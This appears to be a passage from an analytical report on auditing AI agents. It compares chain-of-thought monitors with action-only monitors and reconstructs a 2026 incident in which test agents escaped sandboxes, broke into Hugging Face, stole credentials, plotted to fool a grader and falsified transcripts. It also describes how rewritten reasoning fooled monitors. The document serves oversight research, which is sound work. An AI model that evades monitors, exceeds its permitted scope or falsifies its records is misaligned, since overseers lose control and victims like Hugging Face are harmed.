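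How much less weight can be calculated, as in this example with invented numbers. A company's agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 1% of them, or 100. The reasoning reveals the misconduct in 60% of those 100 runs. The reasoning looks just as bad in 1% of the 9,900 good runs, perhaps because the agent considered something improper and then dropped it.

A monitor that flags every suspicious log will flag 60 bad runs and 99 good ones. A flagged run therefore has about a 38% chance of being bad (60 out of 159). Of the 9,841 runs with clean logs, 40 are bad, or about 0.4%.

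Now suppose a new version of the agent misbehaves just as often, but its reasoning reveals the misbehavior only 10% of the time. The monitor flags 10 bad runs and the same 99 good ones, so a flagged run is about 9% likely to be bad. The 9,891 runs it doesn't flag include 90 bad ones, or about 0.9%, so reading a clean log barely lowers the auditor's estimate from the 1% it was before.

| Share of bad runs whose reasoning reveals it | Runs flagged | Chance that a flagged run is bad | Chance that a clean run is bad |
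|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 159 | 38% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 109 | 9% | 0.9% |

With the new version, the number of bad runs that nobody flagged rose from 40 to 90. The number of flags fell from 159 to 109, so a manager who saw only that number would think the new version was an improvement.

The top row is roughly what defenders of written reasoning hope for when the harm takes long planning. If an agent can hardly carry out the misconduct without writing about it, a clean log lowers the chance that misconduct occurred by a factor of about a hundred. Astra's failure to hide long calculations gives some support for this, at least where the misconduct is recognizable from the reasoning.

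After a complaint, other evidence may already put the chance that the agent did something wrong at 50%. With the 60% agent, an incriminating log then raises that chance to about 98%, and a clean one lowers it to about 29%. With the 10% agent, the figures are 91% and 48%, so a clean log is almost no evidence of good behavior. An incriminating log is strong evidence with either agent, because good runs so rarely contain an incriminating passage.

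Nobody knows whether the share is 60% or 10%. Staged tests can estimate it, but models may not write in tests as they do in ordinary use. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could make its misconduct less visible in a monitorability test when instructed to, but seemed unable to make it more visible.

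Reasoning logs can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's monitor flagged some of Sol's honest coding runs as suspicious because the reasoning described hacks that the model had tried and then undone. An incriminating log is enough to justify pausing an agent and examining what it did. If the log is authentic, it shows that the model wrote about the misconduct, usually before acting, but the boundary record is needed to establish whether the agent went through with it. The stated motive is often the best available evidence of why the agent acted, but the hint tests give reason to look for other causes before accepting it.

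A log that shows no misconduct is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that misconduct would have shown up in it. The auditor needs some reason to think it would have, such as a task too long to do without writing, or recent tests in which the same model's reasoning revealed most of its known misconduct. The text also has to be readable and present, since missing text is not evidence of good or bad conduct. UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style with some phrases whose meaning is unclear, and that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks during its evaluations.

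## Does reading the reasoning catch more than reading the actions?

Even incomplete or misleading reasoning might help a monitor catch misbehaviour that it would miss if it saw only the actions. Researchers test this by giving monitors the same runs with and without the reasoning. Monitors usually do better with the reasoning, but most of the gain comes from a minority of cases, and some monitors do worse when they have more to read.

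### OpenAI's three kinds of test

The broadest comparison is in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. It has 13 evaluations of three kinds.

*Intervention* tests extend the hint experiments. The researchers change something in the agent's input, measure whether its behaviour changes, and ask a monitor whether the input change influenced the agent. In one test, the agent diagnoses a patient with and without seeing the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.

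*Process* tests use mathematics and physics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, which human experts list in advance. An agent that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of the one it used.

*Outcome-property* tests use a fact about the result that researchers can establish without reading the agent's reasoning. For example, researchers give an agent an impossible coding task. If its code passes the task's tests anyway, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

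The monitor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, saw either the reasoning alone, the actions alone (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. Its score was the share of bad runs it flagged multiplied by the share of good runs it passed:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of the bad runs and 90% of the good ones scores 0.81. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI preferred this measure to accuracy because agents misbehave at different rates. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores zero.

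The intervention tests need an adjustment because an agent might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose an agent with no hint guesses among four options, picking the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the hinted answer 85% of the time in total. The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%, from which they can conclude that the hint caused at least the 60-point difference. A monitor therefore gets a perfect sensitivity score if it flags 71% of the hinted answers (0.60/0.85). But the hint actually caused 94% of them (0.80/0.85), so a monitor can miss some real cases and still get a perfect score.

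OpenAI found that monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions in almost every setting, and that monitors that saw everything generally did best. With only actions or short reasoning to read, monitors scored so low that the researchers doubted whether they could reliably detect dangerous behaviour.

In an earlier OpenAI comparison on reward hacking, a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning also caught far more than one that saw only actions. The actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other one missed. OpenAI expected the gap to grow as agents' work became more complex, because a reviewer may struggle to find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code.

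### What these tests can show

Part of the advantage of reading the reasoning comes from the questions used in the tests. The intervention and process tests are about why an agent gave an answer or how it got there, and if the agent's only output is the letter C, an action-only monitor has almost no evidence about either. These tests support keeping the reasoning for investigations into causes, but they don't show that an auditor needs it to establish what an agent did.

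The outcome-property tests are closer to an ordinary complaint because they concern whether the agent misbehaved. Monitors with access to the reasoning caught most of the misbehaviour here too. The researchers checked the cases these monitors had missed, and nearly all seemed to be labelling errors, except in one group of tests where the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing. Some agents in that group claimed to have finished the job, and some of their reasoning contained no sign of the lie, probably because such a simple lie requires no reasoning. A record of the failed tool calls would expose a lie like that, much as the unchanged payment page exposed the false flight booking in the Singaporean and South Korean tests.

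The reasoning was also a poor guide to one form of flattery, for which OpenAI found very low monitorability. The agent had to judge whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly, and the researchers varied whether the user was that writer.

All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models. They may interpret OpenAI agents more accurately because the two use similar wording, so the scores for those agents could be too high. Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check this. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also compares monitors with and without the reasoning, measuring how often a monitor fails to flag an agent that completes a forbidden side task ("percent uncaught"). But at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI monitors on the GPT-5 runs that came with visible reasoning.

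The agents in the study also date from 2025. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The measured advantage may therefore overstate what a monitor would gain from reading the reasoning of these newer agents.

### Monitors that do better with less

A result from January 2026 seems to contradict OpenAI's. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that withholding the reasoning can make a monitor more accurate. Arike and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret sabotage task as well. They tested several monitors in three environments, covering personal assistance, software engineering and machine-learning work. In seven of the eight monitor-environment pairings, the monitor did better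 with less material than with the complete reasoning and tool calls.

The reasoning is still worth keeping, since the monitor that saw only actions was the worst option in five of the eight pairings and the best in none. A two-step method that filters the record did best in seven of the eight. In the first step, a model reads everything and picks out the most suspicious passages. In the second, a model scores the run from those passages and a description of the agent's task. In the software environment, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini doing both steps, this method caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a larger model in the second step, the improvement was 31.5 points.

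The monitor seems to have missed sabotage partly because the agents were open about it. They often wrote about the sabotage, sometimes quoting the instruction to carry it out, and the monitor treated the sabotage as something the user wanted. The monitor also had the user's real instructions, but it missed the mismatch in a long record. The model in the second step had a few quotations next to a task description that didn't match them, which made the discrepancy much easier to spot.

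A perfect reader would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. So the result reflects weaknesses in the monitors and is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the reasoning contains useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* illustrates the same distinction with an agent that explains itself honestly in French to a monitor that can't read French. The choice of monitor probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. OpenAI mostly used GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting, whereas Arike and colleagues used older and smaller models, and filtering helped the smallest ones most. Companies that monitor many runs have a financial reason to use small models, so the problem is likely to persist.

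The studies also separate reasoning from actions differently. OpenAI counts the agent's final answer as an action, while Arike and colleagues count everything except tool calls as reasoning. If an agent writes "I have attached the handbook" in a closing message, an action-only monitor reads that claim in OpenAI's study but not in the other.

OpenAI researchers also improved monitoring by questioning an agent after it finished a run, while its earlier reasoning was still in context. They asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped monitors more when they could read the new reasoning that the question prompted than when they saw only the agent's reply, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. An investigator could use this technique after a complaint if someone had saved the original run in a form that the model could resume.

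### Where the reasoning decides the verdict

Brodsky's September 2026 report in Science News is about cases where the reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter distinguish these cases from others and show how easily a monitor can miss them.

The test used 1,095 recorded runs in which an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on a command-line task, and 984 in which it solved the task honestly. A monitor scored each run from 0 (honest) to 1 (clear cheating). A cheating run counted as caught if its score reached the top 5% of scores for honest runs.

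About 77% of the cheating was visible in the actions. In the other 23%, or 251 runs, a monitor caught the cheating only if it had the reasoning. Catching the cheating required the reasoning in only 9% of the runs where the agent had tampered with something, such as a program or a measurement, but in 34% of the runs where it had left out or only partly done the work. Action records are apparently much better at showing what an agent did than what it failed to do.

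These proportions depend on which monitor reads the actions and on the permitted false-alarm rate. When the researchers varied both, the share that depended on the reasoning ranged from 9.7% to 43.7%. They had already excluded runs in which the agent named its trick in a command, since any monitor would catch those. Reading the actions would therefore have worked slightly better on the full collection.

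The researchers then had another AI model rewrite the agent's reasoning to sound like good-faith engineering. They left every command and result unchanged. The table gives the catch rates for the runs that depended on the reasoning.

| Change to the reasoning | Caught before | Caught after | Runs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to sound innocent | 96% | 4% | 209 |
| The same, without knowledge of later results | 92% | 12% | 50 |
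| Words about hacking removed | 97% | 56% | 209 |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 91% | 85% | 33 |

The last row shows that rewording alone does little harm. In a separate check, the rewritten reasoning described the commands and their results almost as accurately as the original did (0.96 against 0.97). Only its account of the agent's purpose was false, so a monitor that compared the text with the log found no contradiction.

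On a random sample of all the cheating, the same rewriting lowered the catch rate only from 98% to 73%. This overall rate is the "false average" in the title. A company that published only this rate would be reporting mostly on cheating that an action monitor would catch anyway.

The rewriting was done on recorded runs, and agents in live runs did nothing as effective. Shiromani and Richter told agents from three model families to cheat on 27 tasks. The agents produced innocent-sounding reasoning when instructed to, but a monitor calibrated on each model's own honest work caught all 127 cheats. It still caught 124 after the researchers rewrote the reasoning, mostly because 111 of the cheats were visible in the actions.

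### Whether to show the monitor the reasoning

Shiromani and Richter tested whether a monitor could disregard misleading reasoning when told to. The monitor could see everything but was instructed to judge only whether the commands accomplished the task. On the runs that depended on reasoning, its average suspicion score still fell from 0.84 to 0.14 when the researchers swapped in an innocent version of the reasoning. The commands were identical, so the reasoning must have affected the score. Showing a monitor two examples of the trick in advance brought the catch rate back up to only 20%, and evidence from outside the run helped more.

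Withholding the text from a monitor, as Anthropic does with the classifier in Claude Code, is more reliable than asking the monitor to ignore it. But the monitor then misses the 23% of cheats that only the reasoning revealed. For a rough comparison using the study's figures, suppose an action-only monitor catches all of the 77% of cheats that are visible in the actions and none of the rest. A monitor that also reads honest reasoning would catch about 99%. If the reasoning for every cheat were rewritten to look innocent, that monitor would catch about 72%, because the rewriting also made it miss some cheats that were visible in the actions.

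Reading the reasoning raises the share of cheats caught by about 22 points if the agent is candid and lowers it by about 5 if the agent is skilfully deceptive. On these figures, it is worth doing unless more than about four-fifths of the cheats come with deceptive reasoning. Separate monitors for the actions and the reasoning would avoid most of the loss but raise more false alarms, and they would still miss nearly all the cheats that depended on disguised reasoning.

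### Actions alone against newer models

UK AISI's December 2026 report has the most recent figures for a monitor that reads only actions. The researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. For the newest model tested, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, the rate was 32%.

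These figures come from UK AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

An attempt can fail because the monitor raises an alarm or because the model never finds a way out, so the 45% isn't the monitor's miss rate either. The rise from under 15% could mean newer models are better at escaping, better at avoiding attention, or both. All these figures come from a monitor that didn't read the reasoning, so they can't show how much reading it would have added. They do show that a company can't assume an action monitor tested on last year's agents will work as well on this year's. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour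 is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

### A problem that single runs may not show

Some misbehaviour is hard to find in any single run, with or without the reasoning. In a hypothetical example, a model does worse work on safety research without saying so. On closely matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the request describes the work as safety research and 16% when it describes the work as ordinary product development.

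An auditor would struggle to see this by checking one run at a time, because the model leaves most items unfinished under either description. Suppose that items are independent and that the auditor starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be holding back or doing its best. Seeing it fail one item raises the probability that it is holding back from 50% to only about 52%, because a model doing its best would also fail 84% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the auditor would need about 490 items under each description. The real number would probably be higher, since items within a task tend to succeed or fail together.

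The comparison would require very little logging. The auditor would need comparable tasks, a note of how each request described the work, and the grades. But the grades alone wouldn't show whether the model was holding back on purpose or had trouble with the wording of the request. The auditor would need further tests to find out, and reading the model's reasoning might help in choosing them.

A company could look for a similar pattern by checking whether its email agent does worse work for one group of customers. Real complaints differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so the company would probably have to rerun the same complaint with only the customer's details changed. It would also need to suspect a particular difference beforehand.

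### From staged tests to real use

Nearly all these comparisons use misbehaviour that researchers set up, because real cases are rare and developers want to test a monitor before they deploy an agent. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated them. A developer could choose an unrepresentative method in good faith and publish a reassuringly low miss rate. Nobody yet has a dependable way to show that artificial examples resemble what an agent will do in real use.

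That range is wider than many of the differences between monitors that read the agent's reasoning and monitors that don't. A comparison on one set of examples can still be fair, because both monitors face the same attacks. But the result may not hold for agents that misbehave in other ways, particularly if the test agents wrote openly about sabotage because researchers had told them to commit it.

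How much the reasoning reveals can also depend on whether the agent thinks anyone will read it. In one of the environments used by Arike and colleagues, monitors that read the reasoning caught much more when the agent thought its reasoning was private, while monitors that read only the actions did about equally well in both conditions. A test in which the agent thinks nobody is reading could therefore overstate the value of the reasoning in a deployment where the agent knows that someone is. A test can also understate that value if the agent suspects it is being tested and becomes more guarded than it would be in deployment.

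False-alarm rates are just as uncertain. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI didn't calibrate the monitors on ordinary use, and thought they would probably raise fewer false alarms there than in the tests. It also warned that as models become better behaved, staged tests will produce fewer bad runs to learn from. Researchers can still test whether a monitor can correctly identify how an agent did harmless work, but they don't know how well the results predict whether it would catch real misconduct.

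Even a realistic test of a monitor measures only the first step of a company's response. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept 60% of those, a reviewer would see 54% of the attacks. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every run that employees had independently flagged, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

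## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, reconstructed from two kinds of record

The break-in at Hugging Face was real misconduct, and two groups reconstructed it separately. Hugging Face worked mostly from records of what the agents did. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices and also had access to the agents' raw reasoning. The two accounts agree on a good deal but differ on why the agents did it.

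### How a test became a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on its own models. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

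OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate containers meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. But the agents shared a store of software packages. On 8 July, some began leaving each other notes in it, and others exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Two days later, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public, and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on the company's servers. By the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

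About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking. The agents also lacked the instructions and review software that OpenAI gives to customers' agents. In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents break into other systems, but it is more useful for comparing what investigators can learn from each kind of record.

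### Who noticed, and from what

OpenAI had the first warning on 27 June, when one of its security tools flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic took the package store down, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the message board's significance.

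Hugging Face was the first to recognise the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security data connected several signals and flagged the compromise. The company shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Those two days fell mostly on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it.

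Neither did OpenAI. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI, and staff began shutting down the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from that collection because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The matching credentials and server address therefore connected the two cases without anyone needing the agents' reasoning.

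OpenAI monitored some agents' reasoning at the time, but it had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs like this one. It says its current reasoning monitor would have flagged the activity in time, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI makes a similar claim for a tool that reviews tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, that tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. So the incident doesn't show that reading the reasoning was the only way to catch the agents in time. OpenAI also made both claims after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have helped anyway, given how staff handled the one in June.

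### What Hugging Face learned from the actions

Hugging Face published a timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline gives times to the minute and quotes commands word for word.

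Some of this evidence came from Hugging Face's own platform logs, but the list of actions came from a machine outside the company. The agents had taken over a code sandbox belonging to a cloud provider's customer and used it as a base for the attack. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them against its own. The retrieved logs weren't a true boundary record, because the agents had full control of the sandbox, and Hugging Face could use its platform logs to check only the commands that affected its systems. Most victims of an attack won't find the attacker's logs.

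Hugging Face used AI to read the logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

The company used these records to establish how the agents got in, how they spread from one server to its internal network, and what they took. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Customers most needed this information, and the agents' reasoning would have added little to it. Even the researchers working inside OpenAI relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline for the technical details of the attack.

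The actions also contained hints about intent. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noticed that every destructive request the agent sent to cloud services used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is a reasonable inference, but an intruder can also use a simulated deletion to check whether it has permission to do a real one.

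Hugging Face said it was inferring the motive. It believed the agent had guessed that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and had broken in to steal them. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, the security company HiddenLayer's analysis of more than 500 items the agents had left in public repositories, came to the same view. Neither company could check this explanation against what the agents had written to themselves. Both also described the attacker as a single agent, although Hugging Face had noticed that the attack ran across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

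### What the transcripts added

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and the more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that some 700 of those had joined the attack.

They also found a different main motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such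 check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

It would be hard to tell from the stolen files why the agents took them. An agent might take a record of earlier test runs to copy the answers or to study the grading, and the theft would look the same. Hugging Face had to make the same repairs in either case. The motive matters more to OpenAI, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers.

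The evidence for this motive is good but far from conclusive. An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 mentioned the grader and 89 mentioned finding a solution or records of other runs, so most mentioned both. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check this sorting carefully. Access to the reasoning also didn't produce agreement about the motive, since OpenAI, which had supplied the transcripts, still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

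The reasoning gave clearer evidence of whether the agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These examples come from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task.

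Some agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board first. A third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was apparently never sent. In a search of all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried. An auditor with only a log of actions couldn't distinguish those agents from the hundreds that never thought of it.

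### How much of this came from the reasoning

From the messages alone, an investigator could see agents coordinating by handing out assignments, sharing stolen credentials and telling each other to wait. The messages were outward actions that passed through OpenAI's package store, so a good boundary record there would have contained them without anyone logging a chain of thought.

But many messages were so compressed that the researchers couldn't understand them without the transcripts. The first message on the main board was a task name followed by "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". In its reasoning, the sender had worked out that no other part of the target program used the flawed code's output, so nobody could exploit the flaw. It was asking the other agents for ideas.

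The reasoning also explained some behaviour that would otherwise look like incompetence. Agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but might teach the group something about the grader. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose, although it had a very large budget left. It might seem from a log of commands to have given up, but its reasoning showed it had decided that its own chances were already close to zero and that the result would help the team.

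The incident is an imperfect test of how much reasoning adds to a record of actions, because OpenAI's researchers had more than the reasoning. They also had the messages and tool calls that agents made inside OpenAI, most of which Hugging Face never saw. Some of what they learned, including the number of agents, came from these additional records. A fairer comparison would have one team reconstruct the incident from OpenAI's records with the reasoning removed, and another team reconstruct it from the complete transcripts.

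### The terms of access

OpenAI invited the three researchers and gave them free use of its models, but didn't pay them. They spent six days on its premises over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, so they couldn't replay any part of the attack with it.

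They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates to cover. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited them to thirty quotations of raw reasoning, so the report paraphrases many other passages.

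Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. Readers can't check any of this against the transcripts, which OpenAI hasn't published. A company auditing an agent that it rents from a provider might get much less access than these researchers did.

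### Gaps in the fuller record

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how complete these were, the researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about Hugging Face were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

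It then searched for every agent that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked another six to an agent in the collection. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because container resets had wiped recent activity or transcripts had been cut short.

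The check was possible only because the board was a separate record. An investigator with only the first 285 transcripts would have had plenty of vivid reasoning to read but no easy way to tell that most of the activity was missing.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The method was least reliable where an agent had rarely seen the time. Ordinary server logs record times automatically, so they are a better source for the exact order of events.

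More seriously, agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the recorded action or result wasn't the real one. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI said in a report published the same day that none of the tampering it had observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers. Either way, the case for keeping logs where agents can't alter them applies equally to transcripts.

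### Reading the transcripts with AI

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The $400,000 mentioned earlier is an estimate of what their free credits were worth, or about $300 per transcript. Like Hugging Face, they first ran into safety filters, which OpenAI then turned off for them. They say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

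But the AI was often unreliable. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as routine diagnostics. The AI that summarised this episode didn't make the deception clear. The researchers had a second AI review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

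GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about one in twenty of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but aren't confident they would have caught any. Another company's model might have been a safer choice, though OpenAI would have had to let it read the transcripts.

Some of the findings depend more on the AI's judgement than others. A text search identified the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, so that number is fairly reliable. The AI arrived at the figure of 700 attackers by classifying agents' behaviour, and at the breakdown of motives by interpreting what they wrote. The quotations are firmer evidence, but the AI usually chose which passages the researchers saw.

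### What the agents tried to alter

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50%. These agents wanted to alter the record of their actions because they thought the grader would check it. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the grader. They found no evidence of this, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read the chain of thought too. The agents also rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

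The researchers don't know why the agents ignored their reasoning. They suggest that the models may have learned that graders don't look at the chain of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, or that the agents may have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper.

The agents in this incident worked hard to fake the actions in their transcripts, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about these attempts in their reasoning. An investigator who had only the tool calls from those transcripts would have had less warning that some were false. This is one of the better arguments for keeping the reasoning, and it counters the usual argument for relying on action records, which is that reasoning is easy to make look good and actions are hard to fake.

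This finding may not hold for other agents. The agents in this incident apparently expected a grader that would ignore their reasoning. An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning might write less, as Astra did in OpenAI's honeypot test. The evidence is also partly circular, because the researchers looked for signs of doctored reasoning in the reasoning itself. They would have missed an agent that had kept its plans out of the text.

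### The two records and the four audit questions

Neither record could show what the agents would do in other circumstances. OpenAI learned something about that by running new tests with its production harness. It also examined the reasoning from earlier training runs to find out where the behaviour had come from, since no record of the attack itself could have contained that history. In one run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

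| Audit question | Hugging Face's record of actions | OpenAI's transcripts and message board |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Strong on how the agents got in, when, and what they took. Weak on how many agents there were and how they organised themselves. | Strong on the number of agents and how they worked together. Weaker on exact times, with some activity missing and some tool calls false. |
| Did the agents break a stated rule? | Yes: they entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. | Yes: their instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. |
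| Why did it happen? | Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions. | Most agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, though OpenAI still emphasises solutions. The causes in training lie outside these transcripts. |
| What would the agents do in other circumstances? | Almost no evidence, apart from the caution in their simulated requests. | Useful clues, such as the role of impossible tasks and of other agents' example, but only new tests can confirm them. |

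## Does an audit need every token, and can the log be trusted?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in couldn't rerun any part of it, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model. The ability to rerun an agent is one of the best reasons to keep every token. A complete token log contains everything the model read and wrote, in order. A selective log contains only what someone decided in advance to record, such as tool calls, approvals and perhaps the reasoning.

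### What a complete log adds

Most of the extra tokens are usually input, such as files, web pages and the summaries that replace a conversation when it gets too long. These summaries can be important. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during one of UK AISI's hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the attack for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When they put the transcript through the test's standard summarising step, the summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. An agent that resumes work from a summary like that starts with false information about its targets, and an auditor with only a log of commands would not see the summary.

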